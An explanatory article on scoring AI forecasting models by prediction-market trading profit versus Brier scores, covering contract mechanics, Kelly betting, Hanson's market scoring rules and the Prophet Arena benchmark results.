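# Trading profit on prediction markets as a score for AI forecasters

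## What prediction markets pay for and what a Brier score measures

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on yes-or-no questions about future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. Each contract pays a fixed sum to whoever holds the right answer. Traders set the price, which economists and forecasters commonly read as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. Several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) now use these markets to test large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model makes forecasts, bets on them with real, simulated or play money, and is ranked by its earnings. The Brier score, an older way to grade forecasters, compares their stated probabilities with what happened and involves no money. The two measures can disagree about the same forecasts, which is much of the reason trading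 results are hard to interpret.

### One contract from purchase to settlement

Kalshi, a US exchange, issues its contracts in pairs. In the example from Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*, one user pays $0.60 for a Yes contract and another pays $0.40 for the matching No contract. The Yes holder receives the combined $1 if the event happens, and the No holder receives it otherwise. Neither trader can end up in debt, because their payments cover the full payout from the start.

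A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, so if the event has a 40% chance, the contract is worth 40 cents on average. This is why people read prices as probabilities. A trader who pays 60 cents for a Yes contract on an event whose true chance is 80% has an 80% chance of gaining 40 cents and a 20% chance of losing 60, for an average gain of 20 cents. In general, the expected profit on a Yes contract held to settlement is q − c, the gap between the true probability q and the price paid c. A trader who correctly sees that an event is 95% likely therefore earns nothing on average if the contract already costs 95 cents.

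A contract has two prices at any moment. The best bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best bid for Yes is $0.71 and the best ask is $0.74, so the gap between them, called the spread, is three cents. The No side of the same market has a bid of $0.26 and an ask of $0.29, since an offer to buy Yes at 71 cents amounts to an offer to sell No at 29.

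A buyer who wants 100 Yes contracts immediately pays $74. If the event happens, the contracts pay $100, a profit of $26. If it doesn't, the buyer loses the $74. The buyer can also sell early. Selling immediately at the bid brings in $71, a loss of $3 even though nothing about the event has changed. If news later raises the bid to $0.85, the buyer can sell for $85 and keep an $11 profit, whether or not the event then happens.

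That buyer is a taker, someone who accepts an offer already in the book. The person who posted the offer and waited is a maker. Makers can earn money in a way that takers can't. Suppose a maker posts bids of $0.71 for Yes and $0.26 for No, and takers accept both. The maker has paid 97 cents for a pair of contracts that will pay exactly one dollar, and the three cents required no opinion about the event. (The catch is that takers may accept only one of the two bids, which leaves the maker with an ordinary bet, and quite possibly a bad one if the taker had just read some news.)

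Traders may not be able to buy or sell immediately at the price shown on a market's web page. Polymarket, the other large exchange, displays the midpoint between bid and ask, so a market with a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 appears at $0.37. When the spread is wider than ten cents, the page shows the last traded price instead. An evaluator who records $0.37 as the purchase price and one who records $0.40 will compute different profits from the same forecast.

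### Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold

Kalshi and Polymarket both use real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives, oversees Kalshi, which verifies people's identity and country of residence before they can trade. Residents of many countries besides the United States may join. Polymarket runs two exchanges. The CFTC does not regulate its international exchange, which settles trades through programs on a blockchain. Americans can trade there by using a VPN to disguise their location, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). The CFTC does regulate Polymarket US, which opened in late 2025.

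The combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket grew from $2 billion in July 2025 to $53 billion in July 2026, with about $40 billion of the July 2026 figure on Kalshi, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Volume fell slightly to $47 billion in August, after the football World Cup. Polymarket US carried 39% of Polymarket's volume in July, up from 4% in January. Roughly four fifths of July's trading on each exchange was on sports. Politics made up about $0.9 billion across both, less than 2% of the total, so one can tell little from total volume about how much money is behind the price of a typical political question.

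Professional traders have arrived too. Institutional trading on Kalshi, excluding market makers, rose from $0.6 billion in April to $26.3 billion in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, which relays a report by Fortune. The legal status of the sports contracts remains uncertain. US states argue that they are illegal gambling, while the CFTC proposed in October to define them explicitly as swaps under its jurisdiction.

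Manifold, by contrast, uses play money called mana, which it doesn't convert into cash, and new users start with about 1,000 mana, according to Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review*. Any user can create a market, so the site has a very wide range of questions. Traders compete for standing with other users. Manifold also tried a sweepstakes mode alongside the play money but closed it, and reported in an update to investors that usage had fallen short of expectations.

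### Scoring the forecast itself

For a set of N yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who answers 0.50 to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give the short proof. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

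(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p = q. So a forecaster who believes 0.70 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.70, and 0.25 from exaggerating to 0.90. Plausible-looking alternatives lack this property. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.70 and 0.30 from reporting 1, and so would do best by claiming certainty.

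A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell which events are more likely than others. If half the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 0.50 every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 0.90 for half the questions and 0.10 for the rest, if those events happen 90% and 10% of the time respectively. The second forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.25, because the score rewards both calibration and what statisticians call resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't.

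A raw Brier score also depends heavily on the questions. Skill cannot reduce the term q(1 − q), so a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities still averages 0.25 on fair coin tosses and under 0.05 on events that are 95% likely. A model that scores 0.10 on one set of questions may therefore be a worse forecaster than a model that scores 0.20 on another.

### Why evaluators turned to profit

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models real money to trade with, makes the fullest argument for ranking models by money. Part of that argument concerns contamination. A model asked about a past event may have met the answer in its training data, or a search tool may return an article written after the supposed date of the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats both leaks as threats to any forecasting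 test. Live questions guard against them because the outcome doesn't exist yet. This is a good reason to use live markets but not much of a reason to prefer profit, since a Brier score computed on the same live questions has the same protection.

The price also gives the evaluator a demanding baseline, which addresses the problem that some question sets are easier than others. Brier scores can be used for this comparison too, by subtracting the model's score from the market price's score on the same questions. The result is the Brier advantage, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the Alpha Score. If the price is 0.60, the model forecasts 0.80 and the event happens, the price scores 0.16, the model scores 0.04, and the Brier advantage is 0.12.

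Above all, Zhang and colleagues stress that profit requires being right where others are wrong. A model that repeats the market price will have a respectable Brier score on most question sets, but it has no reason to bet and no way to earn anything. They argue that a winning contract bought at $0.99 offers almost no signal, while one bought at $0.20 shows a genuine predictive edge. This holds over a long run of bets, but a single win at $0.20 deserves much less credit, because a correctly priced 20-cent contract wins one time in five anyway. If ten models with no special insight each bought one such contract, on unrelated events, the chance that at least one would win would be about 89%.

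The main objection to scoring forecasters by profit is that profit depends on stakes, timing and costs as well as on the forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov raise it against Prediction Arena.

Trading profit depends on how much a model stakes on each question, while a Brier score depends only on its forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose two models each forecast 0.80 on the same two questions, and a contract paying $1 if the event happens costs $0.60 for each. One event happens and the other doesn't, so both models have a Brier score of 0.34. The model that put $90 on the event that happened and $10 on the other makes $50. The model that split its $100 the other way loses $83. If the larger stake reflected confidence, this difference contains some information about judgement, but two bets are too few to distinguish judgement from luck.

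Profit depends partly on timing because a trader can sell before settlement. A trader who bought at $0.74 and sold at $0.85 made money even if the event never happened, whereas a Brier score would have penalized the forecast that it was likely. That profit might reflect skill at anticipating what other traders will believe, which is different from skill at predicting the event.

Trading costs can keep a better forecast from making a profit. Suppose a model correctly puts the chance at 0.39 in the Polymarket example, where the displayed price is $0.37 and the ask is $0.40. Its forecast is more accurate than the displayed price, but buying at the ask would lose it an average of one cent per contract before any fee, and not betting would earn it nothing. Zhang and colleagues also value open positions at the bid, so under their method a contract bought at $0.40 in that market would be recorded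 at $0.34, an immediate paper loss of 15%.

### What a profit might be evidence for

People who report that an AI model made money on a prediction market may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that the agent trades well, meaning its whole procedure of choosing markets, sizing bets and placing orders makes money after costs. A long enough record of real profit supports this claim directly. Trading well needn't involve forecasting at all, as the maker with the 97-cent pair shows.

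A stronger claim is that the agent has information the price does not reflect. To test it, one could collect the cases where the price was 0.60 and the agent forecast 0.80, and count how often the events happened. If they happened 60% of the time, the agent's disagreement with the price carried no information. If they happened 70% of the time, the agent did have information, and buying at $0.60 earned it ten cents a contract before costs. But its Brier advantage over those cases is zero, because 0.80 and 0.60 are equally far from 0.70. At a true frequency of 65%, the agent would still earn five cents a contract before costs, but its Brier score would be worse than the price's. The two measures can differ because profit on a bet depends on which side of the price the true frequency is, while the Brier score also penalizes overconfidence.

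Trading profit is weak evidence for the boldest claim, that the agent has better judgement than people, partly because some counterparties aren't trying to forecast. UA.News mentions a recycling company that used Kalshi contracts to protect itself against changes in the price of cardboard, and a firm in that position may knowingly accept a small expected loss as the cost of insurance. Other counterparties make well-known mistakes, such as overestimating unlikely outcomes, which a trader can exploit with a fixed rule and no insight into any particular event. The agent may also be faster, and buy on a news story before most people have seen it.

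To compare the judgement of people and models, both must answer the same questions with the same information. ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions, comes closer to this. In results from 2024 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public had 0.121. The best language models of the time scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast for the market questions, so nearly all of their apparent parity with the public came from seeing that forecast.

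## Choosing the rule that turns a forecast into a bet

To make money from a forecast, someone has to decide what to buy and how much to spend. In Prediction Arena, the models made those decisions themselves. An evaluator can instead ask a model only for a probability and then apply a betting rule, a formula that uses the forecast and the market price to determine which side to bet on and how much to bet. The evaluator then knows exactly how the profit depends on the forecast, but has to choose the formula. Different formulas can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

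Below, b is the price of a Yes contract, p is the agent's forecast, q is the event's true probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Fees and spreads are left out, so an agent can buy any number of Yes contracts at b or No contracts at 1 − b, and it holds them until settlement.

### One dollar on the favored side

The simplest rule spends $1 on Yes if p is above b and $1 on No if p is below b. A dollar buys 1/b Yes contracts, so the profit on a Yes bet is

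x/b − 1

and the profit on a No bet is (1 − x)/(1 − b) − 1. At a price of 0.50, a forecast of 0.51 and a forecast of 0.99 both buy two Yes contracts, and both end up a dollar ahead or a dollar behind. The forecast matters only through the side it picks.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, use this one-dollar rule to compute returns for their benchmark, Prophet Arena. They prove that it maximizes expected profit for a bettor who has a dollar to spend on each market and doesn't mind risk. Kelly (1956) had already made the same argument in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, using the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Because his profits don't compound, he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return.

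A dollar bet on Yes earns an average profit of (q − b)/b, where q is the true chance and b is the price, so cheap contracts have a lot of influence on the score. Suppose the true chance is five percentage points above the price. The dollar then earns an average of 50 cents at a price of 0.10, 10 cents at 0.50, and less than 6 cents at 0.90. An agent that knows the true chance has the same Brier advantage over the market in all three cases, because the market's error is the same size.

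### Buying in proportion to the disagreement

It seems natural to bet more when the disagreement is larger. Suppose the agent buys p − b contracts. A forecast of 0.80 at a price of 0.60 then buys a fifth of a contract, or 200 contracts if the evaluator multiplies every stake by a thousand. When p is below b, the number is negative, which means buying b − p No contracts. The profit in both cases is

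(p − b)(x − b)

This proportional rule has a close connection to the Brier score. The Brier advantage on one question is (b − x)² − (p − x)², which factors into (p − b)(2x − b − p). Rewriting 2(x − b) as (2x − b − p) + (p − b), and multiplying by (p − b)/2, gives

(p − b)(x − b) = ½[(b − x)² − (p − x)²] + ½(p − b)²

Under this rule, the profit is half the Brier advantage plus half the squared disagreement between the forecast and the price. The squared disagreement is never negative and doesn't depend on the outcome, so an agent collects it just for being far from the price. An agent with a positive Brier advantage therefore always makes money, but an agent can also make money without one, as in the earlier case of an agent that forecast 0.80 at a price of 0.60 when the true frequency was 65%.

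The expected profit is (p − b)(q − b). For a fixed q above b, this rises linearly with p, so the most profitable forecast is 1, whatever the agent believes.

### Staking a share of one's wealth

Kelly's main subject was a gambler who reinvests his winnings. The gambler receives the results of baseball games between equally matched teams over a private wire before anyone else hears them, and he can still bet at even odds. The wire sometimes reports the wrong winner. If it is right 60% of the time, betting everything on every game maximizes his average fortune, which grows by 20% per bet. But he has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets, because the wire must be right all ten times. If he keeps betting this way indefinitely, he is certain to go broke.

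Kelly had the gambler maximize the expected logarithm of his wealth instead. Each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of those factors add up, and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. Over an endless series of similar bets, a gambler who follows this rule will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of any gambler who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. Kelly stressed that this has nothing to do with how the gambler values money.

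Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, put the result in terms of market prices. Suppose an agent with wealth 1 spends a share f on Yes. It ends up with 1 + f(1 − b)/b if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. By its own forecast, its expected log wealth is

p ln(1 + f(1 − b)/b) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly stake, f = (p − b)/(1 − b). (When p is below b, the agent spends a share (b − p)/b on No.) Substituting the stake back in, the agent's wealth is multiplied by p/b if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. The log growth is therefore

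ln p − ln b if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − b) if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score, or log score, of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. It is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, except that higher is better. If an agent bets the full Kelly stake, its log wealth grows by exactly its log score minus the market's.

Kelly pointed out that the gambler can therefore ignore the odds. With $100 and a forecast of 0.60, the agent can spend $60 on Yes and $40 on No at any price. At a price of 0.50, that buys 120 Yes contracts and 80 No contracts, so the agent finishes with $120 or $80. Under the Kelly formula, it would spend $20 on Yes and keep $80 in cash, which leads to the same two amounts because a Yes contract and a No contract together always pay $1.

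Yang and colleagues show that the one-dollar rule and Kelly's rule are two ends of a family. In each market, the bettor divides a dollar between Yes and No according to its forecast and its aversion to risk. A bettor with no risk aversion puts the whole dollar on the favored side. One with logarithmic utility puts p on Yes and 1 − p on No, where p is its forecast probability of Yes. Halfway between these levels of risk aversion, a bettor with a forecast of 0.60 at a price of 0.50 puts about 69 cents on Yes.

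### An exact forecaster against an exaggerating one

Suppose the market price is 0.50 and the event has a true chance of 0.60. Agent A forecasts 0.60 and agent B forecasts 0.90. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 for A, 0.25 for the market price and 0.33 for B.

The one-dollar rule gives both agents the same score, because each buys two Yes contracts and earns $0.20 on average. The proportional rule scores B higher. B buys 0.4 of a contract and earns $0.04 on average, while A buys 0.1 of a contract and earns $0.01. For B, half the Brier advantage is −0.04 and half the squared disagreement is +0.08, so the reward for distance from the price exceeds the penalty for inaccuracy.

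Full Kelly stakes prefer A. A bets 20% of its wealth each time and B bets 80%. The expected log growth per bet is

A: 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = +0.020

B: 0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.291

If each starts with $1,000 and wins six of ten such bets, A finishes with about $1,223 and B with about $54.

This works only if the evaluator looks at log growth. B's average wealth grows by 16% per bet, compared with 4% for A, because a few very lucky runs pull the average up. After ten bets, the average balance is about $4,400 for B and $1,480 for A, even though B finishes behind A about 83% of the time. An evaluator who ran the test many times and averaged the balances would rank B first.

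Yang and colleagues use the same price and true chance to show that a more accurate forecaster can lose money while a less accurate one makes it. If a model that forecasts 0.45 replaces A, its expected Brier score is 0.2625, still better than B's 0.33. But 0.45 is below the price, so this model buys No and loses ten cents per contract on average, while B gains ten cents. B would be more useful to somebody deciding whether to buy the contract at 50 cents, because that decision depends only on whether the chance is above one half, but the forecast of 0.45 would be more useful for deciding how much to pay.

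### A better Brier score and a losing record

The opposite can happen too. Suppose an agent bets on three markets.

| Price | Forecast | Result | Market's Brier score | Agent's Brier score | Profit on $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | +$0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | +$0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | No | 0.2500 | 0.2601 | −$1.00 |

The agent was more accurate than the market, with an average Brier score of 0.0868 compared with the market's 0.0900, but it lost about 78 cents on three dollars of bets.

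The agent disagreed with the market by nine points on two questions and by one point on the third, but under the one-dollar rule it staked the same amount on each. The proportional rule would have earned $0.018 on the two large disagreements and lost $0.005 on the small one. Full Kelly stakes, placed one after another, would have multiplied the agent's wealth by 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.98, a gain of nearly 19%.

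In this example the agent was unlucky on a near coin toss, and by its own forecasts it expected to make 22 cents. But an agent can also beat the market's Brier score and lose money on average. Suppose that events priced at 0.90 and forecast at 0.99 happen 99% of the time, while events priced at 0.50 and forecast at 0.51 happen only 45% of the time. If there are two events of the second kind for each one of the first, the agent has a positive expected Brier advantage of about 0.002 per question, but loses ten cents on every three dollars it bets. It loses money on the events priced at 0.50 because a forecast slightly above the price leads to the same bet as a forecast far above it.

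Kelly's 19% came with a lot of risk, though. The Kelly stake on a 90-cent contract with a forecast of 0.99 is 90% of the agent's wealth. If one of those two events had not happened, the agent would have been left with about 11% of its money. The calculation also requires each bet to settle before the next begins, since nobody can put 90% of their wealth into two markets at once. An evaluator with hundreds of markets open at once can still add up the log scores, but the total no longer describes an account that anyone could have held.

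### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Most practitioners bet only a fixed fraction, usually called λ, of the full Kelly stake, because betting all of it makes wealth swing wildly and because their probabilities may be wrong. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bets a quarter of the Kelly stake because its probabilities may be wrong.

Beygelzimer and colleagues noticed that fractional Kelly is the same as full Kelly with a more timid forecast. Staking λ(p − b)/(1 − b) is identical to staking (p′ − b)/(1 − b), where

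p′ = λp + (1 − λ)b

The bettor acts as though it had moved its forecast part of the way toward the market price. There is also a Bayesian reason to do this. If the bettor's belief rests on the equivalent of 10 independent observations and it thinks the market's rests on 30, it should give its own view a weight of 10/(10 + 30), so λ is 1/4.

This reverses the ranking of A and B. At quarter Kelly, B's forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.60, which happens to be the true probability, and B's log growth is +0.020. A's forecast of 0.60 shrinks to 0.525, for log growth of only +0.009. The shrinkage that protects an overconfident forecaster from ruin also reduces an accurate forecaster's growth. So quarter Kelly may be a sensible way to trade, but its returns don't rank the original forecasts by accuracy. An evaluator who uses it should say that it scores the shrunken forecast p′.

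### Markets made up of Kelly bettors

If everyone in a market bets the full Kelly stake and takes the price as given, the price that balances purchases and sales is the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. If two bettors with equal wealth forecast 0.90 and 0.30, the price is 0.60. If the event happens, the first bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.90/0.60 and the second's by 0.30/0.60, so they now hold 75% and 25% of the money. If they then make the same forecasts about another event, its price is 0.75.

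Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this transfer of wealth follows Bayes' rule, with each bettor's share of the money acting as the probability that the bettor is right. They simulated 100 bettors betting 150 times on an event with a 50% chance of happening. Each bettor's belief was set at random and never changed, yet the price tracked the observed frequency of the event very closely. When bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth moved between them more slowly and stayed more spread out, and the price remained more volatile.

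They also prove a limit on how far such a market can fall behind its best participant. Over any number of questions and whatever the outcomes, the market's total log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) exceeds a participant's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that participant's initial share of the wealth. For someone who starts with 1% of the money, the limit is about 4.6. The limit holds because the participant's share is multiplied by the exponential of the difference between the two losses, and a share can't exceed 1.

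Real traders don't all bet this way, so the limit doesn't apply directly to Kalshi or Polymarket. But the proof is a useful warning about paper trading, because a simulated Kelly account that buys at historical prices has no such limit. Its purchases never move the price, and no one loses the money it wins.

### Hanson's market scoring rules

The proportional rule rewards exaggeration because the agent buys every contract at the opening price. Suppose instead that the price rises steadily as the agent buys, and reaches p when it has bought p − b contracts. The average price it pays is then (b + p)/2, and its profit is

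(p − b)(x − (b + p)/2)

This is exactly half the Brier advantage. The extra ½(p − b)² term disappears because it was the saving from buying everything at the opening price.

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed running whole markets on this principle. In a market scoring rule, there is always a current forecast, and anyone can replace it with their own. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the forecast they entered minus the score of the one they replaced. A trader can't affect the old forecast's score, so they maximize expected profit by entering the forecast with the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, that forecast is the trader's honest belief.

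Suppose the market opens at 0.50, A moves it to 0.60, B moves it to 0.90, and each earns a dollar per point of improvement in the Brier score. If the event happens, A receives 0.25 − 0.16, or 9 cents, and B receives 0.16 − 0.01, or 15 cents. If it doesn't, A pays 11 cents and B pays 45. If the true probability is 0.60, A expects to gain a cent and B expects to lose nine. B's profit depends on how much it improves on A's forecast, so the order in which agents trade affects their earnings. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator would have to give each of them the same starting price.

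The intermediate forecasts cancel when the payments are added up, so the market's sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the final one. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) recommends the log score, partly because it keeps bets on related events from interfering with each other. For example, a bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday leaves the estimate for Monday unchanged.

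To most traders, a logarithmic market scoring rule looks like a dealer who always quotes a price. If traders have bought y Yes contracts and n No contracts, the price of Yes is

e^(y/L) / (e^(y/L) + e^(n/L))

where L sets how slowly the price moves. With L = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, moving the price to 0.60 takes about 40.5 Yes contracts, which cost $22.31, or 55 cents each. If the event happens, they pay $40.55 and the trader makes $18.23, which is 100 × ln(0.60/0.50). If it doesn't, the trader loses the $22.31, which is −100 × ln(0.40/0.50). These are the Kelly log growth figures for agent A multiplied by 100, except that they are now in dollars. The sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, about $69. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the general equivalence between a scoring rule and a dealer of this kind, and *A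 Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) works out the dealer that corresponds to the quadratic, or Brier, rule.

The guarantee of honesty depends on a few assumptions. Chen and Vaughan state it for a trader who considers only the current trade. A trader who expects to trade again might do better by first misleading the others. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study in which AI agents each receive £1,000 and take turns trading with a logarithmic dealer, adds that the trader must care only about expected money, not risk.

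The trader must also be able to afford the trade. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) handles limited budgets by having traders deposit their budget and report it along with their belief. The new market forecast is then a mixture of the old forecast and the trader's belief, much as in fractional Kelly, but here the trader does best by reporting both the budget and the belief truthfully.

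Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, maximizing expected profit is equivalent to reporting accurate beliefs, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say, because of the way the price moves during a purchase. They also describe the rule as the theoretical foundation of modern platforms such as Polymarket. But the equivalence doesn't hold for an evaluator who takes one price from Polymarket and simulates buying any number of contracts at it, because the simulated price stays fixed.

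### When profit is a proper score

Suppose a betting rule always picks the available bet that would have the best expected result, on some measure such as profit, if the forecast were true. Then that measure is a proper score for the forecast. If the true chance is q, a forecast of q makes the rule pick the bet with the best expected result, so no other forecast can do better on average.

The one-dollar rule maximizes expected dollars on a one-dollar budget, so its dollar profit is a proper score. Kelly stakes maximize expected log wealth, so their log growth is a proper score, but their average dollar profit is not. That average is (p − b)(q − b)/(b(1 − b)), which is the proportional rule's expected profit with a different multiplier. The table applies the test to the earlier example, with a price of 0.50 and a true chance of 0.60.

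| Betting rule and measure | Expected result for A (0.60) | Expected result for B (0.90) | Forecast with the best expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dollar rule, dollars | +0.20 | +0.20 | Anything above 0.50 |
| p − b contracts at a fixed price, dollars | +0.01 | +0.04 | 1.00 |
| p − b contracts at a rising price, dollars | +0.005 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Full Kelly, log growth | +0.020 | −0.291 | 0.60 |
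| Full Kelly, dollars per dollar of wealth | +0.04 | +0.16 | 1.00 |
| Quarter Kelly, log growth | +0.009 | +0.020 | 0.90 |

The one-dollar rule is proper but not what Chen and Vaughan call strictly proper, which would require every other report to do worse in expectation than the honest one. An agent that believes the probability is 0.60 expects the same profit if it reports 0.90.

An improper measure causes trouble even when models report their honest beliefs and don't try to game the benchmark, because it ranks an overconfident model above an accurate one. If developers use the measure to choose between prompts or to train a model, they will tend to select for overconfidence.

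Two strictly proper scores can also rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.9999 for events that are priced at 0.90 and happen 98% of the time. Its Brier score is better than the market's by about 0.006. With full Kelly stakes, however, its log growth averages −0.035 per bet, because it loses 99.9% of its wealth whenever an event doesn't happen. Kelly returns suit an evaluator who thinks false certainty deserves a nearly unlimited penalty. Other evaluators can use the Brier advantage without any betting.

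An order book can also make dollar profit a proper score. Hanson credits the statistician L. J. Savage with observing that, for a single yes-or-no question, facing a proper scoring rule is equivalent to choosing how much to buy from a schedule of rising prices. The offers in an order book form such a schedule. If an agent buys every Yes contract offered below its forecast and every No contract offered below one minus its forecast, and holds them all to settlement, its expected profit is highest when the forecast is honest. Each question's weight then depends on how many contracts were on offer, so two agents are comparable only if they face the same order books.

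## Scoring models by simulated returns

An evaluator can calculate a trading return without placing an order. They record the market price when a model makes its forecast, wait for the event to resolve, and work out what a bet at that price would have earned. This costs little more than running the models, so it can cover thousands of markets. But the return depends on which price the evaluator records and on whether a model may decline to bet, so returns on different leaderboards may not be comparable.

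### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark built by Yang and colleagues, adds 20 Kalshi events a day. An event can contain many yes-or-no markets; "Who will win the NBA championship?" has one for each team. The published results cover 72,136 markets in 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Sports made up 76% of the events, entertainment 8% and politics 7%.

For each event, every model receives the same news, which GPT-4o finds on the web, and the same snapshot of Kalshi's prices, so no model can score better by searching better. Each model then gives a probability for each market. The models forecast each event repeatedly, with each new forecast made halfway between the previous one and the close.

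Forecasts from the last three hours before resolution don't count. Yang and colleagues found that several models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was still far off, but the market overtook them near the end because traders respond to breaking news faster than the models. Leaving those hours out makes sense in a test of reasoning, but it also removes the period when the market is hardest to beat, so the published returns are probably higher than the same models would have earned by betting until the close.

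The returns come from the one-dollar rule. Yang and colleagues report the average payout per dollar, including the stake, so 1.00 means breaking even and 0.943 means losing 5.7 cents per dollar bet. Their main results are below, with 95% confidence intervals. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Payout per $1 |
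| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

Of the five models, GPT-5 ranks first on both accuracy and payout, but the two rankings differ below it. Grok-4 has the second-best Brier score and only the fourth-best payout. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate than Grok-4 but returned 4.5 cents more per dollar.

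The full results cover 23 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and contain larger reversals. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest payout, 0.982, with a middling Brier score of 0.193. GPT-4o came second with 0.970, although 14 entries had better Brier scores. DeepSeek-R1 had a Brier score of 0.303, which is worse than answering 0.50 to every question, but it lost less money than Grok-4. The rank correlation between accuracy and payout across the 23 entries is about 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings.

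Some of this disorder is probably noise. The payout intervals of GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the market baseline all overlap with one another. Claude Sonnet 4's runs from 0.808 to 1.010, so its true average could be anything from a 19% loss to a small profit. Llama 4 Scout is the exception, since its whole interval lies below GPT-5's and the baseline's. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. The models bet on the same events, and comparing them event by event would give a sharper answer.)

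Since sports dominate the data, Yang and colleagues checked their Brier scores on smaller, more balanced sets of events. One set had 152 events, split equally among sports, entertainment, politics and everything else. On that set, GPT-5 scored 0.128 and the market 0.149, and the ranking of the five models didn't change. Yang and colleagues didn't check returns this way, so the payouts above still mostly reflect betting on sports.

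### Why the market baseline loses money

None of the 23 models broke even, and neither did the market baseline, a hypothetical forecaster whose probability always matches the market's. The baseline lost ten cents on the dollar, which seems odd at first because someone who bets at correct prices should break even on average.

Yang and colleagues don't explain this, but the betting rule may explain it. The rule buys whichever side of a market has the higher expected payout per dollar, which is the forecast probability divided by the price. The two prices needn't add up to a dollar. In the Kalshi order book from the first section, Yes costs 74 cents and No costs 29, or $1.03 for the pair. The baseline rescales the prices to sum to one, which turns 0.74 into a forecast of 0.718. By that forecast, the expected payout per dollar is 0.718/0.74, or 97 cents, for Yes and 0.282/0.29, also 97 cents,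 for No.

The baseline's expected payout per dollar bet should be $1 divided by the combined price of Yes and No. An average payout of 0.899 would correspond to a combined price of about $1.11, which is plausible if many of the 72,136 markets attracted few traders. In the simplified version that Yang and colleagues use for their proofs, a No contract costs $1 minus the Yes price, so this source of loss disappears.

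The rule also requires a model to bet every time. A model that forecasts 0.72 in the example above has to buy Yes at 74 cents, even though its own forecast implies an expected loss. An agent that declined every bet would have kept its dollar each time and finished ahead of all 23 models. A model's payout is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the baseline's payout than with 1.00. GPT-5 did 4.4 cents better than the baseline, which represents a bettor with no opinion.

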